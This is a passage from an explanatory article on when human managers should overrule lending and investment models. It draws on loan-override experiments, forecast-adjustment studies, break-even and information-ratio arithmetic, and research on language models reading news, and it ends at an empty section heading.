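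The 70 percent figure also makes it possible to estimate how good the overrides were. On a yes-or-no question, when a person and a model disagree, one of them must be right. So:

Change in accuracy = *d* × (2*q* − 1)

Here *d* is the share of cases in which the person and the model disagree, and *q* is the share of those disagreements in which the person is right. With *d* at 30 percent and a change of −3 points, *q* is about 45 percent, so the bankers were right slightly less than half the time when they disagreed with the network. That isn't very surprising, since they had the same seven facts as the network, never met the borrowers and spent about a minute on each loan.

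In the second stage of the experiment, customers were more likely to follow advice from a banker working with AI than advice from AI alone, and they earned more as a result. Both sets of advice had seven of ten recommendations correct. A fund's clients might similarly be more willing to stay invested when a person is involved, but that person wouldn't need to override the model.

A much larger experiment compared people and a computer working separately. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied an American car lender that randomly assigned applications to an automated system or to human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms. According to Jansen and colleagues' 2021 presentation, about 2 million applications led to some 140,000 loans. The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 percent, and the automated system's loans earned 2.7 percentage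 points more. The automated system's loans also had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower, even though they carried slightly higher interest rates.

*Rise of the Machines* reports that the underwriters and the automated system had similar results on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results worsened sharply while the system's stayed fairly stable. This casts doubt on the idea that people should take over when a case is difficult. But nobody in the experiment overrode a model, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the underwriters had reviewed the system's decisions.

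Some evidence suggests that people can improve on a model without extra facts. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses data from LendingClub, an American lending platform that chose some borrowers at random for human checks after an algorithm had assessed them. Checked borrowers paid higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles. The algorithm's rate and the increase together predicted who would default better than the algorithm's rate alone.

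A higher rate can itself push a borrower into default. Woo and colleagues used a disruption to the platform's funding in 2016 to separate this effect from the borrower's existing risk, and concluded that staff had mostly spotted borrowers who were already risky. They think staff interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm, but checking a borrower's details may also have given staff facts that the algorithm never had. Staff may also have raised some rates just to be cautious, which could drive away good customers.

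### When people know something the model lacks

The best evidence for overrides comes from a randomised experiment in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019). It involved 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later, and so act as lenders. All subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the platform gave about half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to add their expertise and private information. The others saw no change.

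Suppliers that had the slider set limits further from the recommended ones, and over the next two months the share of credit that their customers failed to pay on time fell by 13 percent more than in the control group. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. The extra freedom made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies that used social media. The network could already draw on plenty of public information about those companies, whereas a supplier that dealt regularly with an obscure customer might know things that were not in any database.

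The control group also had some discretion, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Before the experiment, the amounts that suppliers lent differed from the recommended limits by 62 percent on average. The experiment also covers only two months of results, and Costello and colleagues did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare.

Their finding may differ from the one on car loans, where people did worst on the hardest cases, because the cases were hard for different reasons. Jansen and colleagues called a loan complex if its outcome was difficult to predict from the data on file, and an underwriter with the same file has no obvious advantage over the model. Costello and colleagues' obscure customers had little on file, but the suppliers could learn about them in other ways.

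*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from an experiment with professional radiologists. Showing them an AI system's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI system lacked did.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines loan officers' decisions case by case at a Chinese small-business lender. An AI model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The sample contains 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

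These officers granted larger, cheaper and longer loans than the model recommended, and in 61 percent of cases they approved a loan that it had recommended rejecting. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' changes raised profit by an average of 0.209 percent of the amount lent, but lowered it on about 43 percent of the loans.

They then used the officers' written notes and company records to look for features that good changes shared and features that bad changes shared. The table shows how much more or less the officers' decisions added, in percentage points of the amount lent, when a loan had each feature.

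| Feature of the loan | Difference in what the officer added |
|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Notes are among the longest quarter | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| Officer approved it in the busiest hours of the day | −0.23 |
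| Officer approved it just before or after a holiday | −0.38 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had already processed | −0.48 |
| Application came from a remote area that officers rarely visit | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The gains in the upper rows come from what lenders call soft information, or facts that are hard to put into a database. For example, an officer might learn that a borrower's son is willing to help repay the loan. Borrowers with several loans are at the bottom of the table. Assessing them means weighing a lot of recorded data, which the model does well.

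The average gain of 0.209 percent deserves the least trust of these results. Chen and colleagues could not observe what each loan would have earned on the model's terms, so they estimated it, assuming that the borrower would have been just as likely to default. In a discussion of the paper, Miao Liu of Boston College pointed out that this assumption hides the most harmful overrides. If an officer doubled a loan and the borrower defaulted because of the extra debt, the calculation treats the model's smaller loan as a default too. With defaults held fixed, lending more will usually look profitable. Chen and colleagues find similar patterns when they use only loans with a low risk of default, which partly answers the objection.

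Liu also noted that the data contain no rejected applications, because the company can't legally keep them, so the sample leaves out loans that the model would have approved but an officer turned down. Liu expects this omission to exaggerate the benefit of soft information, since the notes mostly record good news about borrowers who got their loans. The omission may also understate the harm from hometown ties and pressure to approve.

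A sudden change in the economy can also leave a model without important information. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied American car lenders that are more likely to automate a decision when the borrower's credit score is above a threshold. Borrowers just above and just below the threshold are otherwise nearly alike. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. After it began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to those on loans that people had approved.

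Human underwriters had responded by making smaller and shorter loans. Khoei argues that they also anticipated layoffs and gave less weight to credit scores that payment relief had inflated. Interest rates on automated loans also rose, which may explain some of the extra defaults. The study compares separate human and automated decisions rather than overrides, but it suggests that people can add more when a model's training data no longer describe the economy.

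### Incentives and workload

Knowing more than the model isn't enough if the person has a reason to misuse that knowledge. A shared hometown could help a loan officer judge a borrower's character, but it cost the lender Chen and colleagues studied about five times as much as the average override gained. They suspect favouritism. The company displayed every officer's progress on a large screen, and those who had fallen behind also made worse overrides, probably because they needed more loans approved.

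The car lender had a similar problem. It set stricter terms for loans above 125 percent of the car's value, and its underwriters bid against other lenders for each customer. Human underwriters tended to win risky borrowers just below the limit by offering them low rates. Jansen and colleagues found that, among loans just below the limit, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower when the automated system had made the decision.

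Costello and colleagues' suppliers also did worse when they faced competition. When customers borrowed from many suppliers, the suppliers with the slider had more trouble getting paid on time than the control group did, but their total orders grew by 68 percent more. They may have knowingly accepted some late payments to win sales, in which case the overrides failed only by the network's standard. A fund manager might similarly accept a lower expected return to keep nervous clients. The firm would have to decide which result it wanted before it could judge the override.

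From July 2024, the company that Chen and colleagues studied judged its loan officers on the default rate of their loans as well as on the number of approvals. Afterwards, officers gained more from what they learned about family support and business prospects, and the damage from hometown ties and remote areas shrank. However, the damage from pressure to keep up with colleagues grew, as did the losses linked to fatigue and to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a model's advice. Making people answer for results seems to help with favouritism, but it can also make them too eager to override the model.

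### How often to override, and by how much

A person who often disagrees with a model that is usually right will probably be wrong in many of those cases. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested this in *The Power of Disagreement*, using a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. Evaluators received either limited or rich information, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. The joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone.

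Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the improvement came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a specific mistake. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The researchers varied what the evaluators could see, although the article describes the experiment as encouraging loan officers to challenge the algorithm. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made them better at choosing when to disagree, without making them disagree much more often.

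The most useful warning sign was a contradiction in the algorithm's output. If it rates an applicant as high risk but lists a steady income and a clean repayment record as the main factors, an evaluator who notices the mismatch has a specific reason to doubt the rating. By contrast, *The Power of Disagreement* reports that general differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not improve the results.

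The formula for accuracy shows why being selective matters. A banker who overrides 30 percent of recommendations and is right in 45 percent of those cases loses 3 points of accuracy, while one who overrides 5 percent and is right in 70 percent of them gains 2 points. But the formula counts all mistakes equally, and a default usually costs a lender more than turning away a good customer.

For *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies where planners routinely adjusted the computer's figures. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests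 the planners were too optimistic.

A plausible explanation is that planners made large changes when they had a specific reason. If the computer forecasts sales of 1,000 pumps and a customer has just promised to order 300 more, the planner has good reason to forecast 1,300. A planner who raises the figure to 1,030 because it looks a little low probably has no such information. Making an adjustment larger doesn't in itself make it better. If a company banned small changes, some planners might exaggerate their hunches.

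Research on other tasks suggests that improving on a good model is hard. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI system alone when the system was stronger. The losses were concentrated in tasks such as making decisions, and the gains in tasks such as creating content.

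Beating the better of the two is a demanding test, and a firm often won't know beforehand which one is better. But the test is fair for a fund that already trusts its model, because without an override that fund would simply follow the model. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and cover many kinds of task and AI system, so the average is weak evidence about any particular manager. The average is also compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, since a few well-chosen corrections can help even when most combinations don't.

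### How far the results apply to portfolios

Accurate information is enough to help a loan officer, but it helps an investor only if the price doesn't already reflect it. If an officer learns that a borrower's family will help with repayment, the loan is safer than it looked, whether or not anyone else knows. But when a portfolio manager learns that demand for pumps is weakening, blocking a purchase of the pump maker's shares helps only if other investors haven't already sold them for that reason.

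Human discretion looked weakest when lenders competed with each other, which is the closest these studies come to a market. In the study by Costello and colleagues, suppliers had worse payment results when other suppliers wanted the same customers. The car lender's underwriters did badly when they cut rates to win a bid. The desire for more business could explain both findings, so neither proves that rivals had the same information. Still, they give little reason to expect human discretion to be an advantage in the shares of a large company, where thousands of investors compete.

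Soft information is also harder to get for a listed company. A loan officer can question the borrower in private and use everything they learn. A fund manager can talk to a company's executives too, but the law in most large markets restricts trading on important information that the company hasn't published. Managers who lend to private companies or buy debts that rarely trade are closer to the loan officer's position.

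Cao and colleagues (2024), whose work Chen and colleagues summarise, built an AI stock analyst and then gave it human analysts' forecasts as an extra input. The forecasts helped most for companies with hard-to-trade shares, volatile earnings, a risk of financial distress or many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. The AI made the final forecast, so the test doesn't show that people should make the final decision. The finding may help explain why brokerage recommendations added so little in Caner and colleagues' simulations, which used only the large, closely followed companies in the S&P 500.

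A World Economic Forum (2014) article on loan officers made a similar distinction. Its author found that officers added value despite their biases, even when an automated model with extensive data was available. But the author listed mutual fund management, along with chess, as a field in which experts had already lost.

Results from investing are also much noisier. Suppose the stocks a manager vetoes return, on average, 1 percent less than expected over the next quarter. If each stock's company-specific volatility is 25 percent a year, as it was for the pump maker, or 12.5 percent a quarter, the manager would need about 625 separate vetoes before the average benefit was twice its standard error. At two vetoes a month, that would take 26 years. Loan officers at the lender Chen and colleagues studied made more decisions than that in an average year.

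The vetoes would also have to be independent. Most small-business loans succeed or fail for their own reasons, but a manager who cuts 500 positions one morning for fear of a recession has made a single bet, and neither the firm nor the manager can learn much from the result. A manager might therefore keep a bad habit for years without finding out, or give up a good one after a few unlucky results.

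The findings on harmful overrides probably apply to funds better than those on helpful ones. The harm from fatigue, favouritism and pressure to keep up with colleagues doesn't depend on whether rivals have the same information, so there is little reason to expect less of it at a fund. The findings on soft information apply only where a manager can learn something that the price doesn't reflect. Correcting a wrong profit figure is an exception, because a manager doesn't need to know more than other investors to see that the model shouldn't trade on it.

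## Deciding whether to overrule a single trade

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave what became the standard example of a justified override. In his example, a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick with the 90 percent estimate. Researchers still call this kind of fact a "broken leg".

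Overriding the formula is justified in Meehl's example because the fact is certain, the formula has no input for it, and its effect is large enough to overturn a confident forecast. Meehl thought such cases were rare, and he usually preferred formulas to experts. A fund manager also has to ask whether the share price already reflects the news, a question that doesn't arise in Meehl's example because nobody trades on how the professor spends his evening.

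A manager who is thinking of blocking a trade can therefore ask four questions, in this order:

1. Is one of the model's inputs wrong?
2. Has something happened that the model's data leave out?
3. Does the share price already reflect it?
4. Is the effect large enough to outweigh the gain the model expects, after trading costs?

The manager can stop asking questions once an answer settles whether to overrule the trade. A wrong input needs correcting regardless of how the share price has moved. If every input is right and the data leave out nothing that has happened, the trade goes ahead.

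### Checking the inputs

Suppose the pump maker splits each of its shares into two, and the price drops from $40 to $20. The data supplier updates the price but not the earnings per share, which should have dropped from $2 to $1. The earnings yield appears to double from 5 percent to 10 percent, so the stock looks like a bargain and the model orders a large purchase.

The manager should correct the figure and run the model again. A veto would stop today's order but leave the mistake in place, so the same order would probably come back tomorrow. The mistake could also distort other orders, because an optimiser that allocates a lot to pump shares will tend to allocate less to similar companies. With the right figure, the model may still produce a smaller purchase, which the manager would have no reason to block.

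An unusually large order is a good reason to check the data, but the checks shouldn't depend on whether the manager likes the stock. Managers who check only purchases of stocks they dislike will correct the errors that make those companies look cheap but miss similar errors in their favourites. The portfolio will drift towards the manager's tastes even though every correction was accurate.

### Finding what the data leave out

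A takeover bid is probably the clearest broken leg in investing. Suppose the pump maker's shares trade at $36 when another company offers to buy them all for $50 each in cash, and the price jumps to $48. A model that follows price trends might now signal a purchase, while one that compares prices with profits might signal a sale. Neither forecast has much bearing on the return, which now depends mainly on whether the deal closes. A shareholder gains another $2, or about 4 percent, if it closes, but loses 25 percent if it collapses and the price returns to $36. The risk model's volatility estimate is also out of date, because it comes from years of ordinary trading.

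Fabozzi and colleagues use a merger as an example of an event whose probability nobody can work out from past frequencies, because a particular merger either happens or it doesn't. People can still estimate the probability. If a share will be worth $50 if the deal succeeds and $36 if it fails, a price of $48 implies about an 86 percent chance of success, ignoring the time until the deal closes, since 0.86 × $50 + 0.14 × $36 is about $48.

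A manager can block a purchase without disputing the 86 percent, because the reason the model predicted a gain no longer applies and the fund would be paying trading costs for nothing. Blocking a sale is harder to justify, because a manager who keeps the shares to collect the last $2 is betting that the deal will close. That bet requires a forecast about this merger, which the fund's model never made.

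Many other events matter less than they seem to, because the model's data include them indirectly. If a big customer cancels an order, analysts cut their profit estimates and the share price falls. A model that uses estimates and price trends will then give a lower forecast, even though it has no data on customers. A manager who lowers the forecast again counts the same news twice, as Greenblatt's clients probably did. The manager can check for this by entering a profit estimate that fully allows for the cancelled order and rerunning the model. If the forecast barely changes, the inputs already reflected the news.

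A scheduled profit announcement isn't a broken leg either, because companies report every quarter and a model's past data contain many such days. Jackson Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested AI trading agents before 598 announcements by large American companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. On average, an announcement moved the share price 2.7 times as much as an ordinary day did. The agents used recent headlines, similar companies' results, short selling and insiders' share sales, but none beat buying before every announcement. That rule earned 0.18 percent more per trade than the S&P 500 after costs, with almost all of the gain in 2020. A manager who blocks purchases before an announcement avoids some risk, but these findings give little reason to think that anyone can tell from public information which announcements to avoid.

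Sometimes the manager just dislikes the stock, perhaps because the industry seems dull or the chief executive made a poor impression at a conference. Nothing has happened to the company, so the trade goes ahead. If the reason is measurable, such as the company's heavy debt, the firm can test whether heavily indebted companies have done worse than the model predicted. If they have, it can add a rule that applies to every stock.

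### Working out whether the price has already moved

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, examined how much a reader of the morning's news can still earn from it. They gave AI models the news about S&P 500 companies published between one day's close and 9:15 the next morning, 15 minutes before the US market opens, and had them forecast how each share would perform. To guard against bias, the researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and kept the share prices for January to July 2026 sealed until they had frozen the analysis.

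The information coefficient measures forecasting skill as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. A value of 0 means no skill and 1 means perfect forecasts. For three commercial models, the coefficient was between 0.074 and 0.077 for the price move from the previous close to the open, but about zero for the move after the open. The models interpreted the news fairly well by the standards of stock forecasting, but a fund that traded at the open was too late to profit.

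A manager who reads the same news before the market opens and vetoes a purchase at the open has the same problem, because the price has already fallen. The veto can still help if the price falls further, but that is hard to judge. When the models in Dehkordi and colleagues' study classified a share's move as too small, the share didn't go on to catch up.

Wang found much the same in 409 cases where a stock fell at least 3 percent on bad news. One type of agent had to state how large a fall the news justified and compare that with the actual fall before deciding whether to buy. A version of this agent based on Google's Gemini called almost every fall an overreaction and bought 96 percent of the stocks. No agent chose stocks better than a rule of buying them all. Over the next 20 trading days, 31.2 percent of the stocks fell a further 10 percent, while 47.0 percent regained at least half of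 the first day's loss. Both outcomes are common, so a manager who has watched many such falls can easily remember cases that support either instinct.

These studies tested computer programs on large American companies and public news. A person might do better, especially with a small company that few investors follow. For a large company, a sensible default is to assume that the price reflects public news, unless the manager can say what other investors have missed.

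The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX is a harder case. Regulators around the world grounded the plane after crashes in October 2018 and March 2019. Michael Hunstad of Northern Trust told Institutional Investor that people can react to such events before the historical data reflect them. That was true of Boeing's accounts, which didn't show the lost deliveries until the first-quarter results came out in late April, about six weeks after the grounding. But Boeing's share price fell by about 11 percent in the two trading days after the second crash. A model that compares last year's profits with today's price would then rate Boeing as cheaper, and might therefore issue a buy order.

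The manager's best response is probably to remove that distortion by replacing last year's profit with an estimate that allows for the grounding and running the model again. If the profit figure falls by the same percentage as the price did, Boeing no longer looks cheaper and the model has no reason to buy more. If the model still recommends a purchase, blocking it makes sense only if the manager believes the grounding will cost more than other investors expect.

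That belief would have been right in March 2019. The American grounding lasted 20 months, and Boeing's shares ended the year about 13 percent below their price two days after the crash, even though the market rose. But the same belief would have been wrong after the first crash, when the shares climbed by more than a fifth to a record high in about four months. A veto that turned out well in 2019 therefore doesn't prove that the manager saw something others missed.

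### The break-even probability

Suppose the model expects the pump maker's shares to beat the market by 0.6 percent over the next month, and buying them costs 0.2 percent. The manager fears that the company will lose a lawsuit, in which case the shares would lag the market by 4 percent instead. Let *p* be the probability of losing the lawsuit, *g* the gain if that doesn't happen, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the trading cost. The expected profit from the purchase is:

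(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* − *c*

A veto pays when this is below zero, which means when:

*p* > (*g* − *c*) / (*g* + *L*)

Here the break-even probability is 0.4 divided by 4.6, or about 9 percent. If losing the lawsuit would cost only 0.5 percent, it rises to 0.4 divided by 1.1, or about 36 percent.

The manager could also sell the shares short. That is profitable only if the expected fall also covers a trading cost, so *g* − *c* in the formula becomes *g* + *c*. The last column below leaves out the fee for borrowing the shares.

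| Loss if the event happens | A veto pays above | Selling short pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36% | 73% |
| 1% | 25% | 50% |
| 4% | 9% | 17% |
| 20% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

When the feared loss is 4 percent and its probability is between 9 and 17 percent, the best choice is to do nothing. This range resembles the one in which the optimiser leaves a holding alone.

A veto gains little when the probability of the feared loss is close to the break-even point. On a $3 million order with a feared loss of 4 percent, a veto saves about $1,800 on average if the true probability of that loss is 10 percent, and about $29,000 if it is 30 percent. If it is 3 percent, the veto costs the fund about $7,900 on average. Because managers can estimate these probabilities only roughly, it makes sense to save vetoes for cases well above the break-even point, though reducing the order is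 another option.

A manager could misuse the bottom row of the table to justify blocking almost any trade, because almost any company has some chance of collapse. The model's 0.6 percent already reflects the usual chance of disaster, since it is an average over past cases that include companies that lost lawsuits, committed fraud or went bankrupt. If that chance is normally 2 percent and the manager puts it at 3 percent for the pump maker, only the extra percentage point counts against the trade. The manager therefore needs a reason to think the pump maker is at greater risk than the average company in those cases.

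Russian shares in early 2022 were much more exposed. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, a foreign manager could reasonably fear that sanctions or a closed market would make them worthless. If the model expected a gain of 0.6 percent, a 1 percent chance of that outcome was enough to justify a veto. However, share prices had already fallen as Russian troops gathered at the border, so the gain if there was no war was probably larger than usual. If that gain was 5 percent, a veto was justified only if the chance of a total loss was above about 4.6 percent. A manager who ignored the earlier fall in prices would have vetoed too readily.

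After the invasion, the calculation no longer mattered. The Moscow Exchange stopped trading shares for almost a month, foreign investors couldn't sell when it reopened, and sanctions made it illegal for many investors to trade some companies' securities. In London, securities that represented shares in Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, lost almost all their value. A model that compared their price with the bank's past profits would have rated them extremely cheap. The firm had to block any order to buy them, whatever the forecast, because the purchase might be illegal and the fund might never be able to sell.

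In a case like that, the firm should remove the stocks from the list the model can choose from, so that nobody has to catch each order. Rerunning the optimiser without a blocked stock is usually better than deleting the order, because the optimiser can then rebalance the other holdings.

### How small overrides add up

A single bad veto does little harm to a fund with hundreds of holdings, but a habit of making them can be expensive. A formula called the fundamental law of active management gives a rough idea of the cost. CFA Institute's *Analysis of Active Portfolio Management* credits it to Grinold (1989), with later work by Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2002):

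Information ratio = transfer coefficient × information coefficient × √breadth

The three terms on the right are:

- **Information coefficient.** This is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, as in Dehkordi and colleagues' study. A typical good value is small. If each forecast said only whether a stock would beat or lag the market, with both equally likely, a coefficient of 0.03 would mean being right 51.5 percent of the time.
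- **Breadth** is the number of independent decisions a year. Its square root appears because the expected profit grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the risk grows more slowly as good and bad luck partly cancel out.
- **Transfer coefficient.** This measures how much of the forecasts' value reaches the portfolio. In a technical appendix, CFA Institute defines it as the expected return above the benchmark from the weights the fund holds, divided by the expected return from the best weights without the extra limits. Both sets of weights carry the same risk. The value is 1 if nothing gets in the way of the forecasts, but limits on short selling and trading often bring it down to between 0.3 and 0.8. Overrides without useful information lower it further.

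Suppose a model has an information coefficient of 0.03 and a breadth of 1,000, and the fund's transfer coefficient is 0.6. The information ratio is 0.6 × 0.03 × √1,000, or about 0.57. If overrides reduce the transfer coefficient to 0.5, the information ratio falls to about 0.47. If the fund's return relative to its benchmark has a volatility of 4 percent a year, its expected return above the benchmark falls from about 2.3 percent a year to 1.9 percent.

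It takes many uninformed overrides to do this much damage. Suppose each one moves a stock to its benchmark weight, and the stocks' returns relative to the benchmark are unrelated. If the manager overrides a random fraction *f* of the positions, the expected return falls to 1 − *f* of its old level but the risk falls only to √(1 − *f*) of its old level, so the transfer coefficient is multiplied by √(1 − *f*). To lower it from 0.6 to 0.5, *f* has to be about 31 percent, which is about six overrides a week with 1,000 decisions a year.

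Suppose the manager also makes 20 overrides a year, with an information coefficient of 0.05, which is higher than the model's. The overrides alone have an information ratio of 0.05 × √20, or 0.22. When two sources of return are independent and the fund divides its risk well between them, the squares of their information ratios add up. The combined information ratio is √(0.47² + 0.22²), or about 0.52.

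| What the manager does in a year | Information ratio |
|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0.57 |
| Makes about 310 uninformed overrides | 0.47 |
| Makes the uninformed overrides and 20 good ones | 0.52 |
| Makes only the 20 good ones | 0.61 |

The manager has more skill per decision than the model but still leaves the fund worse off, because the 20 good overrides don't make up for the other 310. To bring the ratio back to 0.57, the manager would need about 40 good overrides, or a coefficient of about 0.07 on the original 20. If the manager made only the good overrides, the ratio would rise to about 0.61. That figure is optimistic because it assumes the manager can act fully on each opinion, when vetoing a stock only keeps it out of the portfolio and doesn't let the fund profit from its fall.

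CFA Institute warns that nobody knows the information coefficient in advance and that it is hard to tell which decisions are independent. Both problems are worse for overrides than for models, because there are fewer overrides to learn from. Vetoing 20 bank shares for fear of one banking crisis counts as about one decision, which would raise the 0.47 only to about 0.48. But a true broken leg should have a much higher coefficient than 0.05 because its effect is nearly certain, so a few of those a year could be worth more than dozens of ordinary opinions.

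Overrides also make it harder to tell whether the model is working. The transfer coefficient measures how closely the fund's holdings match the model's forecasts, and its square is the share of the variation in the fund's relative returns that comes from how well the forecasts did. That share is 36 percent at a coefficient of 0.6 and 25 percent at 0.5. The rest is noise from the gap between the forecasts and the holdings.

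### What the manager knows when computers read the news

In 2008, a model usually worked from prices, accounts and analysts' estimates, so a manager who read the newspapers often knew something that wasn't in the model's data. Large language models can now turn text into model inputs. *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM* (Lipsky, 2026) describes how the asset manager Quoniam upgraded its system to score the forward-looking parts of news, which tend to be more informative.

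Programs can also do some of what an experienced listener does on a call with a company's executives. In the McCombs School of Business commentary, Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas, says his students use language models to score hundreds of thousands of call transcripts for tone and for contradictions between the prepared remarks and the answers to questions. He says this produces useful signals, whereas asking a language model which shares will rise mostly brings out history it has memorised.

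Many of the old broken legs can therefore become ordinary inputs to the model. News reports quickly cover takeover bids, lawsuits, groundings and sanctions, and a firm can write a rule for each, such as excluding any company that has received a bid. If several funds use the same few language models, as Sury fears, they may also react to a filing the same way at the same time. The price would then reflect the news sooner, leaving a manager who reads it later with even less to gain by acting on it.

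This reduces the manager's advantage but doesn't necessarily give the fund a new one. Dehkordi and colleagues trained a model on news and returns, and its information coefficient for the day's price move was 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025. In the sealed test it fell to 0.020, and none of their preplanned trading strategies held up after costs and an adjustment for the number of strategies tried. A language model may be most useful here for detecting when the fund's other forecasts no longer apply, as in a takeover, rather than for predicting returns.

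A firm that wants to know whether a language model could replace its manager's vetoes should test it on events from after its training ended, because the model may remember how earlier ones turned out. Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker symbol and the dates. The model correctly predicted the direction of the share price for 59.2 percent of earnings announcements from before the end of its training, but only 53.3 percent of later ones. Hiding the company's name doesn't solve the problem. When Dehkordi and colleagues gave commercial models news with the names removed, the models picked the right company out of four in 62 to 74 percent of cases, compared with a comparable baseline of 28 percent.

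Language models also make new kinds of mistakes that people need to catch. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that these models can beat the market, which is an easier test than Wang's comparison of each agent with a simple rule for the same events. It also reports that company filings made the models' forecasts more accurate, but that without supervision the models kept making errors in finding data, interpreting accounts and doing calculations, which made their results unstable. If a manager sees that a program has read a company's denial of takeover talks as a report of a takeover, the manager should correct that input.

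Managers still know some things that no news service covers. They may know that a large client will withdraw money next week, or that dealers have stopped quoting firm prices for a bond. They may also understand the model well enough to see when its response to an event is wrong, as with the fall in Boeing's price. These advantages are narrower than a general feel for companies, but language models are less likely to remove them.

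### Positions nobody can explain

Some models produce orders that nobody at the firm can explain. Martin Lueck and Cliff Asness, two of the best-known people in the field, disagree about whether to accept them. Lueck co-founded AHL, a pioneer of computer-driven trading, and later Aspect Capital, which manages $9 billion. Asness co-founded AQR, a much larger American firm.

In the Financial Times' *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*, Lueck refused to put his name or his firm's reputation on a model if "I have no idea why it took these positions". He wants a hypothesis behind what the model does. He said he left Man Group in 1995 partly to give investors more information about what drove the models. Man Group now requires an economic rationale for new signals. Lueck is happy for researchers to use language models to organise data and run tests, as long as they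 still think about what they are looking for.

Asness told the same newspaper in 2025 that AQR was "surrendering more to the machines". He admitted that the firm was using patterns its researchers sometimes couldn't explain, and that machine learning helped decide how much money to put into trades. He expected this approach to be harder to explain to investors in a bad period but thought it was "clearly worth it". According to Bloomberg's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025), machine learning drove about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund.

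The disagreement is narrower than those remarks suggest. In Morningstar's *Cliff Asness*, a podcast interview from June 2025, Asness said that AQR starts with factors it already believes in. A factor is a characteristic, such as a low price relative to profits, that tends to go with higher returns. Senior researchers used to decide how much weight each factor deserved, based about half on past results and half on whether the factor made sense. Machines now do more of that weighting. Asness warned that a machine allowed to invent its own factors would find absurd ones, like the old rule about selling shares depending on which league's team wins the Super Bowl. People can therefore explain the factors behind a position even if they can't explain the exact weights. The unexplained patterns he mentioned to the Financial Times seem to involve more than the weights.

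Lueck's position is useful in practice to anyone who may have to override the model, because deciding whether an event undermines an order requires knowing what the order depends on. If the model is buying the pump maker mainly because its shares look cheap, news that the company's profits will fall is highly relevant. If the order comes from a pattern in last week's trading, the same news may not matter much. In the loan experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons became better at choosing when to disagree with it. Hedgeweek adds that Lueck considers this understanding particularly important when markets are under stress, because a model's behaviour can become harder to interpret then.

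Asking for a hypothesis should also weed out some patterns that worked only by chance. But this helps much less if researchers write the hypothesis after seeing the backtest, because people can invent a plausible story for almost any pattern.

The argument for Asness's approach is that competitors can easily find patterns that are easy to explain, so the remaining profitable ones may be obscure. A forecast that combines hundreds of small effects may have no short explanation even if every effect is real. Asness told Morningstar that mechanical weighting had done somewhat better than his team's judgment in backtests and in real trading so far. But this is the firm's own account, and he told the Financial Times that the period had been very good for AQR.

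Researchers also disagree about whether more complex models forecast better. Quants have traditionally believed that a model forecasts worse if it becomes too complicated, because it starts to fit noise. Bloomberg's *AQR’s ‘Hard to Believe’ Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025) describes the backlash after an AQR researcher argued that bigger and more complex models might have an advantage.

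Neither view supports vetoing a trade just because it is puzzling. Lueck objects to relying on an unexplained model in the first place. Once a firm decides to use one, blocking the orders nobody understands hurts performance as much as blocking orders at random, unless the puzzling orders do worse than the rest. If puzzling orders make up 31 percent of the positions in the earlier example, blocking them lowers the information ratio from 0.57 to 0.47.

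A puzzling order is still a good reason to look for a wrong input. The manager can change one input at a time and rerun the model to see which ones the order depends on. If a purchase disappears when the previous quarter's earnings figure replaces the new one, the manager should check the new figure. If it is correct, and nothing has happened that the data leave out, the trade should go ahead.

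## Choosing the size of an adjustment

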